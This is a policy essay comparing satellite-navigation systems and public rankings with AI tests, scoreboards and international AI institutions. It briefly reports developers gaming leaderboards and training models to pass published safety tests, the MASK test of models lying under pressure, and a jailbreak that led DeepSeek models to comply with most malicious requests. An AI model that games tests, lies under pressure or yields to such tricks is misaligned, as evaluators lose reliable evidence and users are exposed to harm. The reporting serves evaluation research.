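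American officials replied that a board of civilian and military agencies oversaw GPS, SpaceNews reported. This addressed the complaint about military control, but the board still reported to the US government. European ministers approved Galileo in March 2002, almost two years after the United States had stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal. The Commission expected Galileo to cost €3.2 to €3.4 billion. France's Court of Auditors later put the cost at about $11 billion, according to ITS International's *Europe's satellite projects late and over budget*.

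As the theory of free-riding predicts, some Chinese leaders in the 1980s and 1990s saw no need to pay for a navigation system when GPS was free (Pollpeter, Besha and Krolikowski, 2014, *The Research, Development, and Acquisition Process for the Beidou Navigation Satellite Programs*). By the 2000s the country was richer, and its leaders wanted both an independent military system and a new industry. They committed about $8 billion to extend BeiDou worldwide. Russia had agreed in 2000 to let China guide weapons with GLONASS, but China did not want to depend on Russia either.

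### The missing missiles of 1996

A popular story traces China's decision to build BeiDou to March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan and the army supposedly lost some of them because of a disruption in GPS. Millner and colleagues, who are American military officers, repeat the story as fact.

The story comes from Chan's *'Unforgettable humiliation' led to development of GPS equivalent*, a South China Morning Post article that quotes an unnamed retired Chinese officer. The officer recalled that China fired three missiles and that the first hit its target, but "we lost track of the second and the third". The number is plausible, since Scobell (1999) reports in *Show of Force* that China fired three missiles on 8 March and one more five days later.

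Other details fit the officer's account less well. Taiwan's defence ministry announced on the first morning that one missile had landed in each of the two target areas, Poole reported in The Independent. Later that month, The Christian Science Monitor's *China's Missile 'Tests' Reveal A Potential US Can't Ignore* described Taiwanese officials as unnerved by the missiles' accuracy. Chan's article also links the crisis to a "state-to-state" formula that Taiwan's president did not announce until 1999. None of this disproves the officer's account, since a crew can lose track of a missile that lands on target. But the claim that Washington interfered depends on one anonymous source.

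The crisis could not have prompted BeiDou, because Chinese engineers were already studying a two-satellite system in the 1980s and started the project in 1994, according to *Development of the BeiDou Navigation Satellite System*. The crisis may have helped those who wanted a larger system. Whether the United States had really cut the signal hardly mattered, because Chinese officers believed it could, and Clinton's statement later confirmed this.

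### Using a good and depending on it

China continued to use GPS while it built its alternative, BeiDou. In 2010, GPS still had 95 percent of the Chinese market for satellite navigation receivers, and China's banks, power stations and transport systems relied on it. Even Chinese border troops, who carried BeiDou equipment, apparently used GPS when they needed a more precise position.

A country uses a good if it benefits while the good is available. It depends on the good if losing it would do serious harm before the country could find a replacement. A country can use a good while expecting little of its owner, but to depend on the good, it has to trust how the owner will behave in a crisis.

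Suppose running its own system costs a rival $1 billion a year more than using the free one, and losing the free one in a crisis would cost it $50 billion. Its own system is then worth paying for if the chance of a cut-off is above 2 percent a year. If the rival later runs its power grid and banks on the free system, so that a cut-off would cost $200 billion, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent. These figures are invented, and they leave out jobs and weapons, which make a national system more attractive. The owner of the free system can lower the chance of a cut-off by behaving well, but the rival has more reason to build its own as more of its economy comes to rely on the free one.

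This limits what a funder can expect from a successful AI tool. A Chinese laboratory might be willing to run an American test on its models. The Chinese government would be much less likely to use that test to decide which models Chinese companies may sell, unless it could run and change the test itself.

### What the copies gained by working together

Galileo first caused a quarrel because the EU planned to put its restricted government signal on frequencies that overlapped with the American military signal. The United States could not have jammed Galileo in wartime without also jamming its own signal. Before the two sides settled, EU officials were preparing to offer to jam or switch off Galileo in regions where American forces were fighting, according to a report carried by European Sources Online. The Commission had objected to relying on GPS because Washington could jam it or switch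 it off in Europe.

In June 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed on separate security signals and a common civilian one (The White House, *U.S.-EU Summit*, 2004). They also promised to consult each other before requiring anyone to use a particular system. China and the United States reached a similar technical understanding in 2017. Their *Joint Statement on Civil Signal Compatibility and Interoperability* concludes that using GPS and BeiDou together can give people better service without requiring a significantly more expensive or complicated receiver.

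Ordinary phones now combine several satellite navigation systems, so they can receive signals from more satellites between tall buildings and still have a signal if one system fails. Compatibility made the extra systems useful to everyone, although navigation looks like a best-shot good, where a second version adds nothing. Even the pilots of American U-2 spy planes may use foreign systems as a backup.

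Competition from Galileo may also have improved GPS. An American colleague thanked Hein for Galileo, calling it "the best investment in GPS" because GPS had improved after a period of stagnation. This is one person's remark, but Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) reports that some people suspected at the time that Clinton had improved the civilian signal to undercut Galileo.

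The copies have also made GPS less useful for applying pressure. In March 2026 Al Jazeera reported rumours that Iran was using BeiDou to aim at American and Israeli forces. The UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Fact-Checking Misleading Claim that China's BeiDou is "Unjammable"* (2026) reports that the navigation expert Todd Humphreys would not be surprised if Iranian drones and missiles used BeiDou. If they do, denying them GPS would achieve much less than it would have in 2000.

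### Who decides, and how well it works

Legitimacy is the belief among those affected that an institution has the right to do what it does, and so deserves to be relied on. Part of it comes from who is represented in decisions and whether the procedure is fair. The rest comes from how well the institution works, including whether it is accurate and useful. GPS worked very well, but foreigners had no say in it. China controlled BeiDou from the start, but by 2012 the system had only 120,000 users, about 15 percent of its capacity, and Chinese-made receivers cost more than imported ones and performed worse.

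Improving one part of legitimacy can weaken the other. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, try to balance the two in their design for the UN's scientific panel on AI, which governments were then negotiating. A committee of 15 to 20 experts would write a yearly report. The experts could not have current ties to government or industry, which would protect their independence. But people in industry know most about what the newest models can do, so up to three of them could join each working group that supplies evidence to the committee.

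Governments would take part through a council of 40 states elected by the UN General Assembly. The council would approve the choice of experts and the final report. Any member could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would require a two-thirds vote. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works by consensus and takes much longer to produce each report. Morse and colleagues accept a less demanding rule because AI changes quickly.

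A two-thirds majority on a council of 40 is 27 votes. Neither the United States nor China could veto a finding alone, which should prevent delays to the reports. But 27 governments could rewrite a correct scientific statement over the objections of both, and 14 could block the whole report. Making the panel more representative could therefore make it less accurate. The best safeguard in the proposal is that working groups would publish their drafts before the final versions, so anyone could see what had changed.

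The proposal also shows why representation by numbers may not satisfy a great power. Morse and colleagues want the council to include the leading AI countries by custom, because the panel would lose credibility without them. An election can't guarantee that those countries would win seats.

### Objections to paying alone

The party that pays for a good usually sets the agenda as well. An American foundation might begin by testing whether a model helps with bioweapons, while a government in East Africa would rather know whether it gives safe medical advice in Swahili. Morse and colleagues respond to this kind of difference with separate working groups on access to AI and on economic development, alongside the group on capabilities and risks.

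The funder can also withdraw the good or alter it. Withdrawal is obvious, but if the owner of an AI test changed the scoring in a way that favoured its own country's companies, others might not notice for months.

Relying on a rival's good can also expose a user to spying. An ordinary satellite receiver reveals nothing to the satellite's owner, but BeiDou also offers a service in which a ground station calculates the user's position. Millner and colleagues note that this lets the Chinese government monitor users' locations wherever it has such stations. AI tools also differ in how much they reveal. A developer can run downloaded test software on its own computers without telling anyone, but if a testing service needs access to the model, its operator may learn a great deal about it. An incident database could show its host where a rival's systems are failing.

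A funder may also present its own standards as universal. The postcolonial form of this objection comes from climate politics, where rich countries caused most of the problem and then asked everyone to help solve it. Blomquist and colleagues quote a passage stating that the Global North has used more than three times its share of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions, while the poorest tenth of humanity has produced less than 1 percent of carbon dioxide emissions. Critics argue that treaties can preserve the existing hierarchy by imposing the same duties on everyone in the name of a "global public good." Similarly, an AI safety rule written in Washington or Beijing might slow a poorer country's access to the technology, even though that country did nothing to create the danger.

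The usual reply is that waiting for everyone to agree may mean the good is never built. Blomquist and colleagues take the criticism seriously but also stress urgency, because adding safety measures after companies have released a powerful system is likely to be far harder. Galileo supports the reply. Its member states were allies with a common budget, but they brought what insiders called national "wish lists", and service began 17 years after the first proposal. If the world had waited for a jointly owned system, it would have gone without satellite navigation for decades. But this argument only justifies letting one party start alone, not letting it keep sole control once the good exists.

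### What the remedies cost

Open code and reproducible results are the best protection against hidden changes. A rival can inspect the scoring, repeat the test and keep a copy in case the funder loses interest. But openness lowers the test's quality somewhat, because published questions lose their value, and if the funder keeps some questions secret, outsiders have to take part of the result on trust. Openness also helps less with goods that need constant upkeep. Anyone can learn how to build a GPS receiver, for example, but that would be little help if the satellites stopped transmitting.

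Separate copies run by each side also protect against withdrawal. Building a second satellite system took decades and billions of dollars, but a government could install its own copy of AI testing software in weeks. Keeping the copies comparable would take longer. After their 2004 agreement, the United States and the EU needed three years to settle the design of one common satellite signal, according to *United States and the European Union Announce Final Design* (2007), and AI models change much faster than satellite signals. Each extra copy of a dangerous set of test questions also raises the risk of theft. For ordinary tests, though, separate copies are probably the most useful remedy between Washington and Beijing, because neither has to trust the other's machines.

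Committing funding in advance reassures users that a good will last, but it doesn't change who controls it. In 1996 Clinton promised to stop degrading civilian GPS signals by 2006, and he did so six years early. Europe still approved Galileo, its own system. Funding for GPS still depends on yearly budgets, and in 2025 the US Space Force planned to buy no new satellites. A donor could do better by giving several years' funding to an independent trustee, but would lose flexibility, because the money may go on supporting an outdated test or a poor manager. When users worry about misuse rather than funding, changing the design is more convincing than a promise. Satellites built without the ability to degrade signals gave users assurance that a presidential statement could not, and an AI tool with no remote off switch would do the same.

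Shared boards give rivals a say but slow decisions down. The council that Morse and colleagues propose would meet three times a year, while developers may release several new models between meetings. If the board decides by consensus, either side can stall it, and if it decides by majority, a great power that keeps losing votes may leave. Sharing is harder when the good has military uses. China signed a cooperation agreement on Galileo in 2003 and contributed money, but Washington objected to China becoming a full member. Millner and colleagues write that the EU ended China's involvement, while Hein recalls that it faded as BeiDou matured. A joint board would probably work better for a database of AI accidents than for tests of hacking skill.

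Transferring the good to an international body gives other parties the most say over it, but this is the slowest remedy and can replace dependence on one funder with dependence on many. The nuclear test monitoring system belongs to a treaty's members, and it was still short of money by 2026. Joint ownership can also reduce quality. France's auditors blamed the overruns in Europe's navigation programmes partly on inadequate project management, although technical setbacks also contributed.

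Much of the delay comes from designing a good by committee, so transferring a tool that already works is faster. A funder could build an AI test alone, publish it immediately and commit in writing to a date for handing it over to joint ownership. Other countries could use the test in the meantime, and they would have a reason to help improve it because they would soon partly own it.

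## Do public scoreboards change what governments and AI companies do?

A government cannot opt out of a rival's ranking, although it can build its own satellites if it distrusts the rival's. One well-known economic ranking led many governments to change their business rules, and even China worked to improve its place. AI companies also compete for high scores, but mostly on what their models can do. The evidence that safety scores change companies' behavior is much weaker.

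### How a ranking applies pressure

*Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) gives three main reasons why governments respond to rankings. Domestic critics can use a poor result to attack the people in power. Officials care about their professional reputations, so a minister may change a policy before the next report appears. Outsiders may also act on the result. Credit rating agencies, for example, control little money themselves, but a poor rating can lead investors to pull large sums out of a country. For an AI company, the outsiders would mostly be customers, investors and regulators.

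A ranking also gives everyone the same published facts to argue about, which may make it easier for two governments to agree than if they relied on separate secret reports. Officials who want to dispute a score first have to collect the relevant information, and they may learn something about their own country's performance.

A ranking's publisher has to be believable but doesn't have to be neutral. Kelley and Simmons suggest that a competitiveness ranking from Switzerland would carry more weight than one from Russia, but the ranking they studied, the annual *Trafficking in Persons Report*, came from a great power, the United States. Countries were more likely to make human trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and when the United States put them on its watch list. The lowest-ranked countries can lose some American aid, so shame was not the only pressure. The average result is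 also weak evidence of how great-power rivals respond. The United States put China in the lowest category in 2017 and kept it there for years.

### A ranking that changed business rules

The World Bank's Doing Business ranking provides more detailed evidence. Each year, the Bank scored countries on how quickly and cheaply a company could register, get a building permit, pay taxes and meet other official requirements. It first published data in 2002. In 2005, its staff explained the appeal of a single ranking: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." The Bank ranked every country from 2006.

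Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, compared the rules for starting a business in 134 countries before and after the World Bank's full ranking appeared. They examined the number of procedures, the days required, the cost and the minimum capital, adjusting for national income, growth, political system and World Bank loans. All four measures improved faster after 2006. But they had already been improving, and once the researchers adjusted for that trend, only procedures and cost showed extra improvement, of about 2 percent and 5 percent in a year. Neither result was statistically strong. The test may understate the effect, because governments could already see their scores for several years before the Bank ranked them.

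More than 50 governments had committees that used the Bank's data to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with committees made 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in other countries. Countries with committees rose 11 places in the ranking on average, while the others fell 13. They also gained nearly twice as many places per reform, so they seem to have picked reforms that would improve their rank. But governments that were already keen on reform were probably the most likely to set up a committee, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the ranking.

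Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 investment professionals in the United States to test whether investors cared about a country's rank. All read the same four economic facts about an unnamed country, which was actually India. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the rank of 130 were about one point less likely to recommend investing than those who saw no rank. The gap shrank to 0.6 points, and became less certain, when the researchers allowed for differences between the participants. A rank of 30 made almost no difference compared with no rank.

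A ranking may therefore hurt poor performers more than it helps good ones. The experiment measured what investors said about an imaginary country, not how they invested, but governments that feared a bad rank had some reason to.

India's government reorganised much of its work around the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. Narendra Modi blamed the previous government for India's low place during his 2013–14 election campaign, and as prime minister he promised to lift the country from 130th to 50th and later to 30th. His officials drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's measures. They cut the time to register a business from 27 days to 1. Modi also had India's states ranked against each other, and his finance minister used the low rank of one state, Bihar, to attack its leader before an election. India later climbed 30 places in a single year, to 100th.

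Rivalry with China probably helped. In a second experiment, Doshi and colleagues told Indian citizens that their country ranked 130th and varied what they said about China's rank. People who heard that China ranked high thought it more important for India to do well. Comparison with a rival can create public support for reform, at least when the ranking measures something people want more of.

The reforms were not always as useful as the ranking implied. The Bank measured written rules, and a study found little connection between its scores and what companies reported in surveys. Some companies in countries with low scores for building permits got their permits faster than companies in countries with high scores. Unions objected that the ranking rewarded weaker protection for workers. Doshi and colleagues address why governments made the reforms but take no position on whether the reforms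 were good.

Great powers both complained about the World Bank's Doing Business ranking and competed in it. China led an effort to have the Bank drop the rankings. Russia also pushed back, but President Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise the country's rank from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. The Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* lists Russia among the countries that the Bank credited with the most reforms.

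### How China's rank was changed

In 2017 the World Bank was asking its member governments for more capital while its staff prepared the next ranking. China had ranked 78th the year before, and Chinese officials repeatedly told the Bank's leaders that this rank did not reflect their reforms. The draft put China at 85th because its rules had improved less than those of the countries ranked near it.

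Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021), lawyers whom the Bank hired to investigate, describe what happened next in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*. Aides to the Bank's president asked the staff to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included, which would have raised China to 70th. The Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons and asked for another solution. The staff looked for data they could plausibly reinterpret, and changed three figures on starting a business, borrowing and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, and the published report put it back at 78th.

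The lawyers did not accuse Chinese officials of doing anything improper. Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities* reports that Georgieva rejected the findings about her own role. The board of the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, later cleared her, according to an LSE blog post. But The Economist's *How World Bank leaders put pressure on staff* notes that the Bank's 2020 review had found that its method did not justify the changes.

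Staff also raised Saudi Arabia's score for the 2020 report, so that it overtook Jordan as the country that had improved most. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice at the time. With correct data it would not have been the top improver, according to BloombergQuint's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*. The Bank ended the ranking in September 2021 (World Bank, 2021). Its replacement, which appeared in 2024, scores countries on separate topics but does not rank them overall.

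China had complained, but it had also made reforms. Beijing and Shanghai, the two cities that the Bank measured, simplified their procedures, and China rose to 46th in the 2019 report and 31st in the 2020 report. The Bank found no irregularities in those two results. These reforms are probably the best evidence that a public ranking can change policy in a great power. The case also shows how governments that care about a ranking put pressure on the people who compile it. The Bank was especially vulnerable to this pressure because it needed money from the countries it ranked. A donor that needs nothing from AI companies or from Beijing would avoid that problem, although a government that funds a ranking may favour its own companies.

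### What AI scoreboards measure

Some AI scoreboards compare what models can do, and others compare how safe the models are or how responsibly their developers behave. METR, an American non-profit, measures capability by estimating each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, compares Chinese and American models on ability and security.

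Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on safety. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores how much companies disclose. Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, runs a monitoring platform that tests models for dangerous abilities and checks how well they refuse harmful requests.

| Scoreboard | Who pays | What it measures | Whose developers it covers | A recent result |
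|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit | Companies' safety practices, on 37 indicators | American, Chinese and European | July 2026: Anthropic highest with C+, DeepSeek F |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford and other universities | Companies' disclosures, on 100 indicators | American and, since 2025, Chinese, among others | December 2025: average of 41, IBM 95, Alibaba 26 |
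| Risk monitoring platform | Concordia AI, a social enterprise | Risks from hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control | American, Chinese and European | November 2025: highest risk scores had risen in all four areas within a year |
| Time horizons | METR's donors | Length of software tasks that models can do | American and Chinese | February 2026: about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 |
| CAISI evaluations | US taxpayers | Ability, security and political bias | Chinese, with American models for comparison | September 2025: DeepSeek's models behind American ones in ability and security |

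The AI Safety Index depends on expert judgment. For the July 2026 edition, seven specialists read the same evidence on nine companies and graded them in six areas, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The Future of Life Institute averaged the grades. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The three that failed were xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from France. Six of the nine failed on plans for controlling AI more capable than people.

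Most of the evidence is material that the companies chose to publish, and the institute cannot check whether it is true. It also cannot assess how well companies protect their models from theft, because they rarely disclose this. A company could raise its grade just by describing its existing precautions better, so the Index is no substitute for verification.

### Has a safety score changed what a company does?

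The Transparency Index provides the best evidence that a public scoreboard has changed what AI companies do. When researchers first published it in October 2023, companies scored an average of 37 out of 100. For the next edition, seven months later, the researchers asked companies to submit reports and discussed the results with them. The average rose to 58. Every company in both editions disclosed new information, on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training.

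Companies took part voluntarily and knew that the researchers would score their answers, so the Index probably caused much of this disclosure. But some of the new information was modest, such as a statement that a company did not use human workers to create its training data. Disclosure is also easier for a company than restraint, and none of these results shows that a company delayed a model or tested it for longer.

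The gains did not last, and in 2025 the average score fell to 41. Meta's score halved, and Mistral's fell by more than two-thirds. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) shows that only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before. The researchers had made the indicators harder, which explains part of the fall, but some companies also became more secretive. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

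The five large American companies in the Index that belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues think these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. This fits the investor experiment, in which a bad rank did harm and a good one barely helped. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Business customers may ask more questions than the public, although the Index cannot show that this explains the high scores.

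Scores may also influence companies through the law. Wan and colleagues report that the EU drew on the 2023 Index for the transparency rules in its AI Act, and that the Index also informed a bill in the US Congress. A legal duty can still apply after a company loses interest in its score, so this influence may last longer than the voluntary disclosures of 2024.

The Future of Life Institute wants the grades in its Index to create reputational pressure that offsets the pressure to compete. In its 2026 report, the institute does not attribute any change in a company's conduct to the Index. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework, but the institute notes that several companies updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Those laws explain Meta's fuller framework at least as well as the Index does.

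Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have replaced it. The grades may have slowed this retreat, but nothing in the record shows that they did. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's questions in 2026, including Z.ai, so at least one Chinese developer thought answering was worthwhile. xAI did not answer, for the first time since the Index began.

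There is no public evidence that DeepSeek changed its models because of CAISI's evaluation, or that any developer changed its behavior because of Concordia AI's platform. People often cite METR's time horizons in debates about how fast AI is improving, but it is hard to name a decision by a government or company that would have been different without them.

*The Geopolitics of AI Benchmarks* (Deshmukh, 2026) points out that companies include capability scores in product launches. But developers of the most advanced models rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). They evidently expect customers and investors to care more about what a model can do than about how it does on those tests.

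### Gaming a leaderboard

Some companies work hard to raise their capability scores. On the Arena leaderboard, formerly called LMArena, visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that it had adjusted to please voters. It ranked second. The publicly released version later ranked 32nd.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on the same leaderboard and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it launched Llama 4. If a company submits 27 equally good versions, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also found that large companies received far more of the voting data than makers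 of open models did, and that training on such data could raise a model's results considerably.

The leaderboard's operators replied that any developer could ask for private tests, and that submitting more versions was not unfair to others. They also disputed some of the figures. New votes after a model's release do gradually correct a lucky start. Several of the critics worked for Cohere, which the leaderboard ranks, so they had an interest in the outcome too. But none of this addresses the problem that Llama 4 exposed, that the ranked model differed from the released one. A scoreboard can prevent this by testing only the version that customers receive.

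The same remedy is harder to apply to safety. A developer can train a model to refuse the exact requests in a published test while leaving it easy to misuse in other ways. Keeping some questions secret would make this harder, but it would also reduce trust in the test somewhat.

### When a safety test measures ability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues examined whether common safety tests measure anything separate from general ability. They ran dozens of language models on tests of knowledge and reasoning, combined each model's results into one capability score, and checked how closely each safety test followed that score. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had a correlation of about 0.8 with the capability scores, where 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical. A company could therefore improve its "safety" result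 just by building a more capable model.

By contrast, results on some measures of bias, and on whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, had little to do with capability. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. A safety test that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful, since a model that understands instructions well may really cause fewer accidents. But a good score on such a test tells us little about how hard the developer worked on safety.

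In 2025, some of the same researchers built a test called MASK that measures honesty separately from knowledge. They first ask a model what it believes, then pressure it to say something else and check whether the two answers conflict. Larger models scored higher on knowledge but not on honesty. The AI Safety Index now uses a set of tests from the same organisation, the Center for AI Safety, that covers honesty under pressure.

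A company's capability does not determine its overall score in the Index. The three highest-ranked companies are leading developers, but xAI, which also builds advanced models, failed. The experts marked it down partly because its Grok model had produced sexual images of real people, including minors. They also warned that good results on standard safety tests show only basic competence, and that some companies that do well on them face lawsuits over users' suicides.

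### Tests that wear out

Capability tests become less useful as models improve. The estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 6 to 98 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge the model. METR might be unable to distinguish two models that differ greatly in ability. New, longer tasks would solve this, but they are expensive to produce because someone has to pay skilled people to complete them first.

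Replacing a test also breaks the comparison with earlier years, as happened with the Transparency Index in 2025. A funder can reduce the problem by running the old and new versions together for one edition, so readers can see how much of a change in scores comes from the new test. This costs more, and donors may neglect such routine work after a successful launch.

Quality varies even among well-known tests. Stanford CISAC's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* describes a review of 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria. Most were strongest in design and weakest in implementation. A single funder may therefore do more good by paying for maintenance, clear instructions and repeat runs of an existing test than by launching a new one.

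### When a rival writes the test

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek contained information that any developer could use. When testers used a common trick to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Outsiders could check much of this because anyone can download DeepSeek's models.

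But the US government presented the results as a reason to buy American AI. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Besides technical flaws, the report measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. Chinese officials could easily dismiss the whole report as propaganda, including the findings that would have made DeepSeek's users safer.

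Deshmukh, writing from India, extends the wider worry about imported standards to AI tests, because American companies and universities design most of the influential ones. Studies in India have found caste and religious stereotypes in AI models that Western fairness tests often miss. She argues for "evaluation sovereignty", meaning each country should be able to design and check its own tests. But separate national tests would make models harder to compare across borders unless the test designers agreed on a common core.

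The AI Safety Index tries to address such complaints. One of its seven experts, Yi Zeng, leads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and all seven received an explanation of Chinese law. The law matters because American companies often publish voluntary safety promises, while Chinese companies mostly follow government rules. A ranking that rewards such promises would favour the Americans even if both groups behaved equally well. Some of this bias probably remains, since the Index advises all three Chinese companies to publish their own safety frameworks.

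Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation, tests Chinese and American models by the same method on its platform, which makes the accusation of foreign bias harder to sustain. If Concordia AI and an American tester found the same weakness in a model, neither government could easily blame the finding on the other's politics. A donor therefore has a practical reason to support two independent scoreboards with some tests in common, even though one would be cheaper.

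### Why it matters what the ranking rewards

A capability ranking encourages companies to build stronger models sooner, because each gain in ability also brings publicity. It may have a similar effect on governments by showing them how close their rival is, which can make a race more dangerous in some conditions. A safety ranking could reverse the incentive for companies by rewarding caution, but it has to compete with the rewards for capability.

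Suppose a developer has one month left before a release and can spend it either making the model more capable or testing it more thoroughly. The invented figures below show the extra sales each choice would bring.

| | Capability work | Safety testing | The more profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only a capability ranking exists** | $30 million | $0 | Capability work |
| **A safety ranking exists, but few buyers use it** | $30 million | $10 million | Capability work |
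| **Large buyers require a good safety grade** | $30 million | $40 million | Safety testing |

In the second row, the safety ranking has created a real reward for testing but changed nothing. A funder might do better to persuade governments, insurers and large companies to use an existing safety grade in their contracts than to improve the grade. Doing Business had the advantage that governments believed investors were watching its rankings.

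A safety ranking can also discourage restraint if the results are bad. Some developers now say they might relax their own precautions if competitors are less careful, so failing grades for their rivals give them an excuse to do less. If the ranking showed that their rivals were testing thoroughly, they would have less reason to fear falling behind.

### Shared tests for military AI

Governments could also use tests to reassure each other. *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, an essay from the Washington policy institute CSIS, proposes common tests for military AI as a confidence-building measure. Such measures are agreed steps that make war by mistake less likely, such as advance notice of a missile launch. For example, experts from several countries would write tests for systems that warn of a nuclear attack, to check that they work as intended and cannot start a launch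 by accident.

An earlier CSIS project shows what such a test might look like. In 2025 its researchers gave seven language models 400 foreign policy scenarios and recorded which actions they recommended. Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 favoured escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. These were ordinary commercial models, so the results are not direct evidence about the systems armies use. But an officer in either country would want to know if a planning tool had such a tendency.

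States have good reasons to keep test results secret, since a poor score would reveal a weakness and a good one might reveal an ability. CSIS acknowledges this and suggests that governments will need incentives to take part, but doesn't work out what those would be. A modest version could avoid the problem, at least at first. Both sides would help write the test, and each would run it privately on its own systems, so neither would learn the other's score. Each could still fix its own faults, and would know that the other could too. This would reduce the risk of an accident, though it wouldn't prove that either side had acted on its results.

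The essay also recommends the plan as a way for the United States to lead in setting global standards and as part of a strategy to counter Chinese influence. That argument may help in Washington, but it gives Beijing a reason to refuse. China would more readily accept a test that both governments had helped write from the start, though the United States could not then claim it as its own.

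## What have smaller states and donors built for AI, and have the United States and China used it?

The American and Chinese governments have reason to distrust each other's AI tests, but neither has much to fear from Singapore or Switzerland. Since 2023, several foundations and smaller states have paid for AI goods that both powers could use. Building these goods has been easier than getting both powers to use the same one, and it is harder still to get either power to change its policy because of it.

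| Good | First funder | Known money | US government | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | United Kingdom | No separate figure | Backed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one | Nominated an adviser |
| Inspect, testing software | United Kingdom | Part of an institute's budget | Its testing body has used it | No known official use |
| Alignment Project, research grants | United Kingdom | £15 million, later £27 million | Not a funder | Not a funder |
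| AI Verify and Moonshot, testing tools | Singapore | No separate figure | Matched AI Verify to its own guidelines | No known official use |
| Apertus, an open model | Switzerland | 20 million francs for a wider programme | No known official use | No known official use |
| Network of AI institutes | Member governments | Each member pays its own staff | Founding member | Not a member |
| UN scientific panel | UN budget and four donors | Amounts undisclosed | Voted against its members | Voted for its members |
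| Current AI, a foundation | France, foundations and companies | $400 million | Not a backer | Not a backer |

There is no documented case of either power changing its policy because of one of these goods. Scientists and companies from both countries have contributed to several of them, but the two governments have mostly backed different ones.

### The report that Britain started

In November 2023 Britain invited the United States and China to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 30 countries agreed to produce a shared scientific report on the risks from the most advanced AI. The UK government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead the work and supplied the secretariat. It agreed to keep supplying the secretariat until the participating countries found a long-term international host for the report, but set no date for the transfer.

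Britain was still the main host more than two years later. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists a secretariat divided between the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The British Crown owns the text, though anyone may reuse it under an open licence. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who could comment on drafts but not overrule the writers. The report makes no policy recommendations, so a government could support it without promising to do anything.

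China, India, the European Union and the UN each nominated an adviser for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Bengio confirmed that the United States declined to back it, although American officials had commented on earlier drafts and the Commerce Department had backed the 2025 edition. The department gave no public explanation. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI still reviewed the text.

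Britain had done little between the two editions of the report that would explain why the United States withdrew its support. The second edition kept the same chair and narrowed its subject to risks from the most capable systems. The larger change was in Washington, where a new administration was also leaving the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement. American policy seems to have determined whether the United States backed the report, rather than the report influencing American policy.

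The report may have influenced the wider discussion. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private meeting of policy specialists in July 2026. Participants saw different international forums converging on a common list of risks, including biosecurity and job losses, and partly credited this report and a similar one from the UN. This is an informed impression, and forums that list the same risks may still be far from agreeing on how to address them.

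### Software, grants and a Swiss model

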